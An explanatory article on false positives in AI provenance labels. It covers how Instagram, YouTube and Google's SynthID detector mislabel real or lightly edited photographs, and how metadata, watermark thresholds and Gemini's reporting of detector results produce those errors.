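# The costs of false positives in AI content provenance labels

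## What is an AI provenance label, and when is it a false positive?

In May 2024, Instagram's owner, Meta, began showing the label "Made with AI" on images. The technology site Mezha.Media listed several real photographs that Instagram had given the label, including one by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer.

An AI provenance label, or AI label, is a notice to viewers that AI made or edited a picture, video or recording. Provenance is the record of where a piece of media came from and what has happened to it since. Large platforms adopted these labels in 2024, when YouTube began asking uploaders to declare realistic synthetic video and Meta announced labels for images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Lawmakers in the European Union and China have followed with disclosure rules, which Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) describe in *That's another doom I haven't thought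 about*, a study of how people use AI labels. The EU expects its rules to help against disinformation.

A false positive is an AI label on authentic media, meaning a camera or microphone recording of something that was really there, even if someone retouched it slightly afterwards. Counting retouched recordings as authentic causes considerable difficulty, as discussed below.

### Four signals

A platform can use four kinds of evidence to decide whether to label an upload: the uploader's declaration, metadata in the file, a watermark in the pixels or sound, and a classifier's output.

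Most platforms rely on uploaders to identify synthetic content. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn all require people to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead. The test in YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* is whether a viewer "could easily mistake" the content for a real person, place, scene or event. Creators don't have to disclose animation, special effects or the use of AI for "production assistance". This process gives the platform one person's statement about a file. That person may be lying, or may not know how the file was made, as when someone reposts a stranger's clip.

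Declarations can also produce false labels. On 2 December 2026 Meta announced that it would limit the reach of realistic AI content that it detects but the creator has not declared. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a creator can become eligible for recommendations again by requesting a review or by declaring that AI made the post. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, took this as a sign of more false positives to come. A photographer flagged by mistake therefore has some reason to declare, falsely, that AI made the photo.

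Metadata is descriptive information stored in the file. The most important field for AI labels is the digital source type, defined by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. It takes one value from a fixed list. IPTC (2024) defines "digitalCapture" as media captured from a real-life source with a digital camera or recorder, and "computationalCapture" as several such frames merged by software. The output of an image generator should carry "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", and a photograph in which a generative model has filled in or extended part of the frame should carry "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia". The field does not record how much of the image was changed, so a portrait with one speck of dust removed and a street scene with an invented crowd can have the same value. The field is also unsigned. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining IPTC metadata*, notes that one command in a free utility can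 add or delete the tag without leaving any trace in the file.

C2PA, an industry standard that users see as Content Credentials, supplies the missing signature. Software that supports it attaches a manifest, which is a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin and edits. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest must record whether someone created the file from scratch or opened it for editing, and a file whose creation involved content must also have a digital source type. The signature exposes tampering but doesn't ensure that the signed statement was correct to begin with. C2PA (2025) states that Content Credentials show whether provenance information is well-formed and untampered, not whether it is "true".

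Metadata of either sort is easily lost. A screenshot doesn't keep it, and IPTC complained in 2024 that uploading a picture to Facebook or another social platform was one of the main ways it disappeared. An empty field is therefore weak evidence of how a picture was made.

A watermark is harder to lose because it sits in the content itself. An AI tool adds an invisible pattern to the pixels or the sound, and a matching detector can find it later. Google's watermark, SynthID, survives screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Google opened its detector to everyone in October 2026, but Constantin (2026) cautions in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* that it cannot catch every fake. It detects only watermarks from participating tools (OpenAI joined in May 2026),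 so it finds nothing in pictures from other generators. A positive result is also limited, which matters a good deal for photographs. Google told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that the watermark cannot show whether AI made the whole image or only modified an existing one (*A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*).

Classifiers, also called AI detectors, are models that look for faint traces of the generation process and return a score, without needing cooperation from the maker of the generating tool. A classifier estimates a file's history from its current content, with no record of that history, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, looked at pictures that seemed to show Donald Trump kissing a woman on a golf course. The detector ZeroGPT rated them "93% real", while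 a SynthID check found the watermark of OpenAI's tools. In 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found the opposite case, in which a detector from the company Hive classified an authentic video of a café as AI-generated. A slight blur in the background, apparently from a filter or light edit, seems to have caused the error.

Platforms combine these signals, and the rules for combining them show which ones a platform trusts. *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes the system YouTube has used since May 2026, which relies first on the uploader's declaration. If the uploader does not specify and YouTube's internal signals detect significant photorealistic AI, YouTube adds the label. A creator who disagrees can change it, but the label is permanent on videos made with YouTube's own AI tools and on videos whose C2PA metadata marks them as fully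 generative. YouTube therefore trusts signed metadata more than its own detection, which is reasonable as long as the software that wrote the metadata got it right.

All four signals concern how somebody made a piece of media, not whether the event in it took place. IPTC deliberately left "deepfake" out of its vocabulary because the terms describe a method of creation, regardless of the creator's intent. An untouched camera photograph with a false caption is misleading but does not deserve an AI label. In July 2026, the fact-checking site Snopes found the SynthID watermark in a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell lying in a hospital bed, covered in tubes. The watermark showed where the picture came from, but not how ill McConnell was. The picture was fabricated, although he had gone into hospital in June.

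### The error table

Leaving aside, for a moment, photographs that somebody has partly altered with AI, every item on a platform falls into one of four cells.

| | Has an AI label | Has no AI label |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic media** | False positive | Correct |
| **AI-made media** | Correct | False negative (missing label) |

The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that get an AI label:

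false positive rate = false positives ÷ all authentic items

If a system labels 50 of 10,000 authentic photographs, its false positive rate is 0.5%. The calculation uses only the top row of the table, which excludes AI-made pictures, so the rate alone is not enough to determine what share of a platform's labels are wrong. That share also depends on how much of the material is AI-made (the base rate) and how much of that the system catches.

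A platform that raises its classifier's threshold for applying an AI label will mislabel fewer authentic pictures but miss more AI-made ones.

The bottom row of the table is easier to test because testers can generate the pictures themselves and know what they are. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, ran such an audit in March 2026. According to IPTC's summary, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models, but some pictures from Meta's generator were labelled on Instagram and not on other platforms. Testing the top row requires authentic files whose full history someone can vouch for, including any filters applied. For pictures already in circulation, testers often have to rely on the word of whoever posted them.

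### Wrong on the facts, wrong in scale, misread

Much of what people post was captured with a camera and then partly changed by a generative model. The table doesn't account for this because it treats media as either authentic or AI-made. A false positive can therefore be either a label that is factually wrong or one that overstates how much AI changed.

A label is factually wrong when nobody used AI. The most likely recent example comes from Full Fact (2026), which found that Google's detector had marked five images from politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted the images said they were neither made nor edited with AI, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. Full Fact is right to call the images only "apparently real", because the evidence that the detector was wrong comes largely from the people who posted them.

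A label is wrong in scale when somebody used AI only for a small edit but the label presents the whole picture as AI-made. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) describes a deliberate example. The site's staff removed a tiny speck from a photograph with Photoshop's Generative Fill tool and uploaded the result to Instagram, which labelled it "Made with AI". A generative model had supplied a few pixels, but hardly anyone would gather from the label that the rest of the picture came from a camera.

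Sensible people disagree about how small an edit must be for an AI label to count as a false positive. In the comments under an article about the Instagram label on Fstoppers, another photography site, two readers argued over a picture of a Mazda whose licence plate had been retouched out. One held that the picture was "simply not real", and the other replied that it was real and merely retouched. Both knew what had happened to the file and differed only over what to call it, so better detection would not have settled the argument. Such disagreements also affect measured false positive rates, because testers who class the Mazda picture as authentic will get a different rate for the same tool than testers who class it as AI-made.

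Careful wording can prevent some false positives. In October 2024, IPTC renamed its two main AI terms "Created using Generative AI" and "Edited with Generative AI". A platform that shows viewers this distinction avoids the worst errors about how much of the content AI produced. Google's "made or edited" also avoids them, but doesn't tell viewers which applies.

A misread label is literally true, but viewers take it to mean that a real event did not happen. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture on X of a real arrest, altered to show the arrested activist crying. In a first test by The Intercept (2026), Google's chatbot reported traces of Google's AI tools in the image, but a later test contradicted this. An "edited with AI" label would have been accurate, but a viewer who concluded from it that the arrest never happened would have been wrong.

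There is experimental evidence that people draw such inferences. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 participants to judge news posts with pictures, and found that they were more hesitant to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI-made images. Those labels were correct, so the images belong in the bottom left cell of the table. Misreading a correct label is a cost of labelling but is not, strictly speaking, a false positive.

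A better detector can fix only the labels that are wrong on the facts. In PetaPixel's test, a perfect detector would have found the generative edit, and the mistake would have come afterwards, when "somebody used AI here" became "Made with AI". Greater sensitivity could even make errors of scale more common. When NewsGuard tried several detectors on images with purely cosmetic AI edits, a tool named ScamAI was the most likely to flag them as AI, which could count as either the highest detection rate in the group or the highest rate of wrong labels. A rule about how much editing counts helps with errors of scale. Meta's December 2026 policy doesn't require labels on minimally edited images, and YouTube puts the notice for slightly altered videos in the expanded description, away from the player.

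Even a perfect detector and a perfect rule would not prevent people from misreading a label that is already correct. A viewer who wants to know whether the arrest happened needs evidence from outside the file, such as a witness, a court record, or a second photograph from another angle.

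## How does a small edit put an AI label on a real photograph?

An AI label that overstates a small edit can originate in the editing software, before the photograph reaches any platform. PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* repeats the site's speck test with a picture of a beach in Türkiye and reproduces the metadata that Photoshop writes.

### From film to feed

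The beach picture was shot on 35 mm film. A film camera writes no metadata, so the digital file has no signed record of the capture. In Photoshop, PetaPixel's writer selected a tiny imperfection near the top right corner and ran Generative Fill, which uses Adobe's image model, Firefly, to replace the selected area with generated pixels.

On export, Photoshop wrote a C2PA manifest into the file. In a picture edited with Generative Fill, the relevant entries are these:

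| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| JUMD Type, JUMD Label | C2PA identifiers | Mark this block of data as a C2PA manifest |
| Actions | A list of creation and modification steps | Record what the software did to the file |
| Software Agent | "Adobe Firefly" | Identifies the tool behind a step |
| Digital source type | A term from IPTC's list | Records how the material came about |
| Claim generator | An identifier for a program | Identifies the program that assembled the manifest |
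| Signature | A cryptographic signature | Exposes later tampering |

For the beach picture, the digital source type should be "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", not the "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" of a wholly generated image.

The writer uploaded the file, and Instagram labeled it "Made with AI". At the time, Meta described its trigger only as "industry-standard indicators". According to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*, the company planned to start with images whose metadata already contained the information, and used both the C2PA and IPTC standards. Meta has since been more explicit, at least about advertisements. In July 2026, Social Media Today quoted the company as saying it uses methods "such as C2PA" to find the work of other firms' AI tools, and that "when we detect this metadata, we label the content accordingly".

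### What PetaPixel tested

Nobody outside Meta could inspect the system in 2024, so PetaPixel varied the edits and watched for the label. It first removed the same speck with three older Photoshop tools: the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill and the Clone Stamp. The result looked the same each time, and Instagram added no label. Then PetaPixel pasted the picture it had edited with Generative Fill into a new document and saved that. Instagram didn't label the copy either.

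The pasted copy is the better evidence. It lacked the manifest but still contained the generated pixels, so a classifier or a watermark detector would have had almost the same material to work with. The photographer Eric Paré got the same result by accident. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* reports that Instagram labelled the pictures he had taken on the Uyuni salt flats in Bolivia, but not his screenshots of them. These are only a handful of uploads, but they all suggest that metadata triggered the label.

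PetaPixel went on to try other tools and several image generators:

| What PetaPixel uploaded | "Made with AI" label? |
|---|---|
| Photo edited with Generative Fill or Generative Expand | Yes |
| Photo edited with Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or Clone Stamp | No |
| Photo edited with Generative Remove (Lightroom, Camera Raw) | No |
| Photo edited with Neural Filters, Sky Replacement, AI noise reduction or Super Resolution | No |
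| Generative Fill edit pasted into a new document | No |
| Image generated with DALL-E, Firefly or Meta's own tool | Yes |
| Image generated with the online version of Stable Diffusion | No |
| Screenshot of an image from Meta's own tool | No |

Generative Remove was the exception, as Instagram added no label when PetaPixel used it to take a lamppost out of a canal scene. Like Generative Fill, the tool uses Adobe's Firefly model to paint over an unwanted object. The edited file had no C2PA manifest, but its retouching data contained the word "firefly" in a field called "Fill method", so a mention of the model in the metadata was evidently not enough to trigger a label.

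Adobe told PetaPixel that Generative Remove was still in early access and that Content Credentials would be attached automatically once it became generally available. Whether a real photograph gets a label therefore depends partly on the release schedule of the company that makes the editor. A photographer could use the tool to remove a lamppost in June and get no label, then do the same after the general release and get one, without any change at Instagram.

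In the last two rows of the table, the label is missing because of the same weakness. The screenshot of Meta's own AI image went unlabeled even though it still showed Meta's visible AI mark. Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as real can avoid the label with a quick screenshot, while a photographer's picture gets labeled if they export it normally and leave the metadata alone.

### Why a speck counts as much as a kitten

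In another test, PetaPixel used Generative Fill to swap a dog on a desk for a kitten. Instagram gave this picture the same label as the beach with the missing speck. The behaviour fits a simple rule:

show the label if at least one recorded step used generative AI

Under a rule of this kind, one qualifying step is enough to trigger the label, and more or larger steps make no difference. If the speck was 40 pixels across in a 12-megapixel photograph, the generated patch would be about 1,600 pixels, or 0.013% of the picture, but the label would apply to all of it. Sky Replacement, which can replace the entire sky, did not trigger a label, so the presence of the label had very little to do with how much of the picture had changed.

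Platforms could have used some of the lost information. A platform can tell a generated image from an edited photograph if it reads the value of the digital source type instead of only checking whether it refers to AI. Andy Parsons, who directs Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials, told PetaPixel that platforms should describe a picture as made with AI only if AI generated all of it, and should otherwise let viewers open the full Content Credentials. This advice suits Adobe, which sells AI editing tools, but the metadata can support the distinction.

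The speck and the kitten would still have the same digital source type. Recording the size of the edit would separate them, but it would not always separate harmless edits from misleading ones. *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* (Leibowicz, 2024) gives the example of a fake video of Joe Biden cursing. If the only AI-generated part were a single profanity, the amount of AI would be tiny and the deception just as serious. *Towards Responsible AI Content* gives an example in which no new objects are added. Colour correction is normally cosmetic, but not if someone uses it to change a politician's skin colour. That paper comes from the Partnership on AI, where Leibowicz works, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups. No metadata field records whether an edit changes what a viewer would conclude from the picture, and it is hard to see how editing software could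 fill in such a field.

### "Made with AI", May to July 2024

Meta's labels grew out of a case that did not involve AI. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped so that he seemed to touch her inappropriately. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip could stay up because Meta's policy then covered only AI alterations. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board recommended in February 2024 that the company label misleading altered media instead of removing it. Meta began applying the labels in May 2024. They relied on AI indicators and on what uploaders declared, so the metadata trigger would have missed the Biden clip.

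Photographers began complaining almost at once. Peter Yan asked Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, on Threads why his photograph of Mount Fuji had the label. Yan wrote that he had not used generative AI, "only Photoshop to clean up some spots". But PetaPixel reported that he had removed a rubbish bin with a generative tool, so the label was right that he had used AI but overstated how much of the picture it had changed. Mosseri asked whether Instagram had added the label automatically, and the label later disappeared from the picture.

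His mistake seems to be common. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* cites an unnamed social media platform, which reports that many creators did not know they had done any AI editing that would trigger a label. This is understandable when two buttons in the same program remove the same speck and only one of them uses a generative model. A photographer's sincere denial is therefore fairly weak evidence that no AI was involved. This matters for the remaining complaints of 2024, where nobody reconstructed the file's history.

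The best-known case is Pete Souza's. Instagram put the label on his photograph of a basketball game, which he had shot on film about 40 years earlier. According to a copy of The Verge's report on thevergetoday, Souza suspected Adobe's cropping tool and the flattening of layers. heise online reports that he suspected a change in how Adobe's software saves JPEG files, and adds that the label later disappeared from his pictures. Both explanations are guesses. PetaPixel's published tests did not cover an ordinary crop or a flattened file, but they found that Generative Expand triggered the label. Photoshop offers this tool when a user drags the crop frame beyond the edge of the picture. A crop could therefore have triggered the label, but there is no evidence that Souza used Generative Expand, and he maintained that he had not edited the picture with AI.

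The cause of the label is less clear in Paré's case. He said that he had run his salt-flat pictures through an AI noise-reduction program, and PetaPixel took this to be the cause. Its later test of AI noise reduction in Adobe's software produced no label. PetaPixel's first explanation could still be right, since it didn't identify Paré's program and another company's software may write different metadata. DIYPhotography's *Instagram is now labeling real photos as “Made with AI”* reports that Monika Rohfeld, who had photographed a man on Coney Island, told a Facebook group that she had only adjusted contrast and lightened or darkened some areas by hand. If her account is complete, the label was wrong, but nobody published the file's metadata. TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* suggested that Photoshop's content-aware tools might set off the label, but they didn't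 in a test.

PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024) reports that by late June the examples included a photograph of a cricket team in India lifting a trophy, and that Meta said it was "evaluating" its approach. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info". It conceded that the old labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", and explained that retouching tools had added industry-standard indicators to pictures that had only minor edits. Meta did not mention Photoshop, but its explanation is consistent with PetaPixel's tests.

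The new label, "AI info", was vaguer than the old one but no longer false. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that, according to a spokesperson, the text users saw when they tapped on the label would stay the same. It was a general description of generative AI, with no information about the particular picture. Instagram still labeled the beach photograph without telling users that AI had only edited it.

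Meta described this problem again in a case study for the Partnership on AI, released in November 2024. The summary, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* (Partnership on AI, 2024), says Meta "discovered" that its system was flagging content with minor AI edits, which surprised many creators. The case study also predicts that AI will soon be involved in much or most of what people see online, in which case a notice that AI was used would tell viewers almost nothing.

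Neither account says how many real photographs got the label. The closest evidence is in the Partnership on AI's list of lessons, where one organisation reports that most of the AI-edited content on a social media platform had only cosmetic or artistic edits. If that holds for Instagram, most of the "Made with AI" labels that edits triggered in 2024 overstated how much AI had changed the photograph. According to the same article, some platforms would rather apply too many labels than too few, partly because of that year's elections.

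### From the post to the menu

The renamed label relied on people tapping it to learn more, and hardly anyone did. By Meta's count, Instagram users saw "AI info" on more than 330 million pieces of content over 29 days in October 2024. The label appeared on screens over a trillion times, and users acted on it, for instance by tapping it, a little over 60 million times, or about once every 17,000 views. Nearly everyone saw only the two words on the post. The count includes labels that uploaders chose themselves, and Meta cautions that it may leave out some content that people edited with AI.

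By then Meta had begun to treat edited pictures differently, under a change it announced in September 2024. According to its help page as of April 2026, Meta shows "AI info" on a post if a signal from another company's tool indicates that AI created the content. If the signal indicates that AI modified the content, the notice appears only in the post's options menu. The page doesn't list the metadata values behind this distinction, though IPTC's two terms would be the obvious choice. Under this rule the beach photograph would lose its visible label, and so would the kitten photograph unless the person who posted it disclosed the edit.

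Even Meta's written rules don't apply this distinction consistently. Content edited with Meta's own AI tools may still get an automatic label or a visible watermark, so the same small retouch can have different results depending on whose software did it. Meta applies a broader rule to advertisements, labeling them when it detects that another company's generative tools created or edited them. When Instagram introduced an "AI creator" tag for accounts in May 2026, Social Media Today quoted it as saying that it adds "AI info" whenever it detects that "AI tools were used in the creation process". A photographer who read only that announcement could reasonably expect a label for removing a speck with an AI tool. Meta's December 2026 rules are clearer on this point. Harrison Dupré reports that they require no label for minimally edited images.

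A notice in a menu does less damage to a real photograph, but it still gives only a yes or no. Few people are likely to look for it, since few tapped the label when it was in plain sight. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026), a decision about a fake war video, the Oversight Board called on Meta to show users details of where media came from, at scale and based on provenance standards. Photoshop had written some of those details into the beach photograph's file before the upload.

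### The errors of September 2026

Complaints continued after the notice was moved. In early September 2026, The Verge reported that Instagram's labels had been going wrong for several weeks. According to the summary in AInauten's *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)*, users said that Meta had automatically put an "AI Content" label on images they had neither created nor edited with generative AI, while actual AI images went unlabeled. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) adds that several users traced the label to small edits in the design program Canva, particularly its background remover.

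Removing a background, unlike filling in a speck, doesn't require the software to generate anything. It identifies which pixels belong to the subject, now typically with a machine-learning model, and deletes the others. If that was all these users did, a label implying generated content was wrong, even if an AI model drew the outline. But they may, like Yan, have used a generative feature without realising it.

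The cause is not known. gen-ai.news mentions faulty reading of metadata, an overly broad detection model and gaps in the coverage of other companies' tools as possible causes, and neither summary includes a reply from Meta. Under the policy on Meta's help page, a file with only a "modified" signal should have had its notice in the menu, so the visible label must have some other cause. Canva may have exported the file with a signal for created content, which could happen if the program treats each finished design as a new work. Instagram may instead have misread a correct signal, or relied on a detector that examines the pixels rather than the metadata.

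PetaPixel's method from 2024 would largely distinguish between these explanations. Someone would upload a photograph as the camera saved it, then the same photograph after background removal in Canva, then a copy of the Canva version without its metadata. If only the second upload got a label, the trigger would be in the metadata, and reading the digital source type would show whether Canva or Instagram was at fault. If the third upload got a label too, the likely trigger would be a watermark or a classifier.

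## Why do watermark detectors sometimes flag real pictures?

A watermark is a faint pattern that the detector has to separate from the picture around it. Some unmarked pictures happen to resemble marked ones, so the detector can flag them by mistake. Reading metadata doesn't carry this risk, because a manifest is either in the file or missing.

### A test with 32 coin flips

A simplified watermark might hide a fixed string of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, in a picture. The detector extracts 32 bits from every picture, marked or not, and compares them with the string. In an unmarked picture, the extracted bits are unrelated to the string, so each has a 50% chance of matching.

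There are 2³², or 4,294,967,296, possible results, all equally likely for an unmarked picture. If the detector requires all 32 bits to match, only one of those results produces a flag, so the false positive rate is about 2 in 10 billion.

Such a strict rule would also miss most of the marked pictures. Compression, resizing and filters corrupt some of the bits. If each bit has a 95% chance of surviving, all 32 survive in only 19% of marked pictures. To find the others, the detector has to tolerate a few mismatches. Suppose it accepts 28 or more matches. The number of results that now produce a flag, counting those with four mismatches, then three, two, one and none, is:

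35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1 = 41,449

Dividing by 4,294,967,296 gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000, or some 9,650 false flags per billion unmarked pictures.

| Matches required | False flags per billion unmarked pictures | Marked pictures found, if 95% of bits survive |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 30 or more | 123 | 79% |
| 28 or more | 9,650 | 98% |
| 26 or more | 267,500 | 99.9% |

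Lowering the required number of matches from 28 to 26 finds only 2% more of the marked pictures but produces about 28 times as many false positives. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding whether it is worse to miss marked pictures or to flag unmarked ones.

Real systems differ from this example, mainly because their bits do not behave like independent, fair coin flips. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) note in *SynthID-Image*, the Google DeepMind paper on the company's image watermark, that earlier research had found this. Suppose the 32 bits in the example come in 16 pairs, and the two bits in a pair always match or fail together. Each bit still matches half the time, but the detector is in effect flipping only 16 coins. The chance of 28 or more matches in an unmarked picture rises from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 480. An engineer who relied on the coin-flip formula would underestimate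 the false positive rate by a factor of more than 200.

### How Google sets the threshold

SynthID keeps detection separate from the payload, a hidden message that can identify the generator or company behind a picture. The detector first computes a single score for whether a watermark is present. After training, Google's engineers choose a threshold for that score to meet a target false positive rate.

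Gowal and colleagues avoid the coin-flip assumption by comparing each new picture with a calibration set, a collection of pictures known to be unmarked. For a set of n pictures, they calculate:

p = (1 + number of calibration pictures that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

If nine of 9,999 calibration pictures score at least as high as the new one, p is 10 ÷ 10,000, or 0.1%. A detector that flags only pictures with a p of 0.1% or less should flag at most 0.1% of unmarked pictures. With n calibration pictures, p can't be smaller than 1 ÷ (n + 1), so limiting false flags to one in a million requires about a million unmarked calibration pictures.

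Repeating the calculation with a set of marked pictures gives a second p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be if the watermark were present. A score can be too high for a typical unmarked picture and too low for a typical marked one. The paper proposes letting the detector abstain in such cases, which keeps both kinds of error within their limits but leaves some users without a verdict.

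All of this depends on having enough calibration pictures and on new pictures resembling them. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026), a benchmark of other watermarking methods, set thresholds on 100 images, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, and then tested them on 500 new images. Two methods stayed at about 1%, but the other five had rates between 1.7% (Tree-Ring) and 3.4% (PRC). The small calibration set probably explains much of the gap. The 99th percentile of 100 scores is practically the second-highest score, and on average about 2% of new images will score higher than the second-highest of 100 old ones. The two methods that stayed near 1% had 100 scores per image, because the benchmark tested each image against 100 different keys.

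The published figures for SynthID are for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. Gowal and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, with 30 kinds of alteration such as cropping, compression and Instagram-like filters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of the alterations varied at random, and 99.72% when every alteration was at its most severe. The best rival found 90.62% and 83.37%, respectively.

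The researchers set every detector to a 0.1% false positive rate so that they could compare how many watermarks each one found. The figure is therefore not a measurement of how often SynthID is wrong. It is also an average over the severe alterations, so the rate may be lower for an untouched photograph and higher for some heavily filtered ones. The detector that the public uses may have a quite different threshold.

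Even so, the 0.1% figure helps in judging scale. According to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, a short summary of a TechCrunch report, Google receives a million verification requests a day. If half of them concerned unmarked media, that rate would produce 500 false flags a day. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors eventually to check most of what people share online, through social media and search engines. At the same rate, a billion unmarked pictures would produce a million false flags, so automatic labelling on that scale would need a much stricter threshold than the benchmark's.

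### A real photograph with a real watermark

A detector can also flag a photograph of a real event because the photograph does contain a watermark. Google adds SynthID to the output of its AI tools, whatever the input. Someone who uploads a holiday photograph and asks for a tidier background gets back a watermarked picture, even though most of it came from a camera.

The detector is correct in this case, but if a platform turns the result into "made with AI", the label overstates how much of the picture AI made, as did the label on PetaPixel's beach photograph. A stricter threshold would not help, because the watermark may be perfectly clear. It would help to know which part of the picture the AI tool changed. For videos, Google's Gemini chatbot already reports the portions in which it found a watermark, though Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* warns that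 the watermark may not run through all of a portion. Gowal and colleagues list the handling of "fractional watermarks" as future work.

Watermark detectors may miss very small edits. The help page lists "Likely too small an edit" as a common reason for an unclear result. Watermark detection therefore has a rough lower limit on the size of edit it can detect, unlike the metadata rule that Instagram seems to have used in 2024.

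Someone could also deliberately watermark a real picture to make it look AI-made. Gowal and colleagues consider such forgery one of the main threats to the system. As one defence, they suggest that the company keep a compact fingerprint of each picture its models generate, and accept a watermark only if the picture also matches a stored fingerprint.

### When a chatbot reports the result

Until October 2026, most people who wanted to check for Google's watermark had to ask Gemini. Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced the feature that November in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. According to Google's instructions, as quoted by the news site Mind Matters, Gemini would check for the watermark and "use its own reasoning" to give more context. The user therefore reads a chatbot's account of the detector's result, and the chatbot can misreport a correct result.

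The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes an early case in which Gemini gave conflicting answers about a White House picture of an activist, Nekima Levy Armstrong, crying. In January 2026, reporters uploaded three files to Gemini: the White House picture, a cropped copy, and a version that Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted less than an hour earlier, in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. Gemini first answered that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in the first two files and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story on that basis. After Google replied that it could not reproduce the result, the reporters tried again. Gemini's second answer did not mention SynthID, called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic. Its third answer, less than an hour later, cited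 SynthID and stated that Google's AI had not made the picture.

At most one of these answers about the watermark can be right, but someone had altered the picture, so the case is not a false positive. Noem's version shows the alteration, and the White House did not dispute it. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene, also said that Levy Armstrong had not cried. It is still unknown whether the first check reported a watermark that wasn't there or the third missed one that was. The Intercept gave Google the files, and Google's spokesperson eventually wrote, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." The Intercept had not kept the exact wording of its first question.

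Six months later, a fact-checker managed to produce false positives on demand. Schenk, in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, reports that Gemini had given contradictory answers about the same video in different chats. He set up a test with four files whose history he knew:

- a picture of a robot that he had generated with Gemini
- a short AI animation of the robot
- a phone photograph of a man
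- a phone video of the same man

He then opened four chats and uploaded two files to each, one after the other, asking about the watermark each time.

| First file in the chat | Second file | Gemini's answer on the second file |
|---|---|---|
| Real photo | AI image | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI image | Real photo | Watermark (wrong) |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

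In every chat, Gemini repeated its answer for the first file when asked about the second. Colleagues reproduced the pattern with other files, even when the first was an image and the second a video. Each time, a graphic in the chat window indicated that Gemini was contacting a detection tool. Schenk therefore suspects that the mix-up happened somewhere between the detector and the chatbot's reply. That seems the most natural explanation, and it would mean that changing the detector's threshold could not have prevented the error.

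This is the clearest evidence of false positives in any of the SynthID cases, because Schenk did not have to rely on a stranger's account of where the real files came from. He advised users to open a new chat for each file until the problem was fixed. On 16 July 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had rolled out a fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

The bug does not obviously explain what happened in January. In The Intercept's first answer, files in the same chat got different verdicts, whereas the bug gave every file the same one. Uploading several files together may have caused some other confusion, though this is a guess. Google's help page now limits users to one file at a time.

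Gemini can also go wrong by adding detail that the watermark doesn't supply. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, describes a generated picture of President Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. Google's tools had produced the whole picture, but Gemini said someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two men. This error makes a fake look partly real, the opposite of a false positive, but a chatbot that guesses how much of a picture is AI-made could just as well overstate the amount of AI in a retouched photograph.

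### Five politicians' pictures

Google launched the public SynthID Detector on 7 October. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, describes it as a "standalone platform", which means users no longer need to go through the chatbot. According to Novak, it recognises watermarks from tools made by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao.

Two weeks later, Full Fact published its investigation into the five politicians' images that the detector had marked as "made or edited" with AI. Since Google's update, the detector has returned "Unsure" for those images.

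"Unsure" is a weaker verdict, but it doesn't clear the pictures. If their scores were ordinary for unmarked photographs, the verdict would probably have been that the detector found no watermark. An uncertain result suggests that the scores still lie between those of typical unmarked and typical marked pictures. The pictures could be real photographs with unusually high scores, or photographs with a weak watermark from a small AI edit. A press officer could have tidied up a picture with an AI tool without telling the politician.

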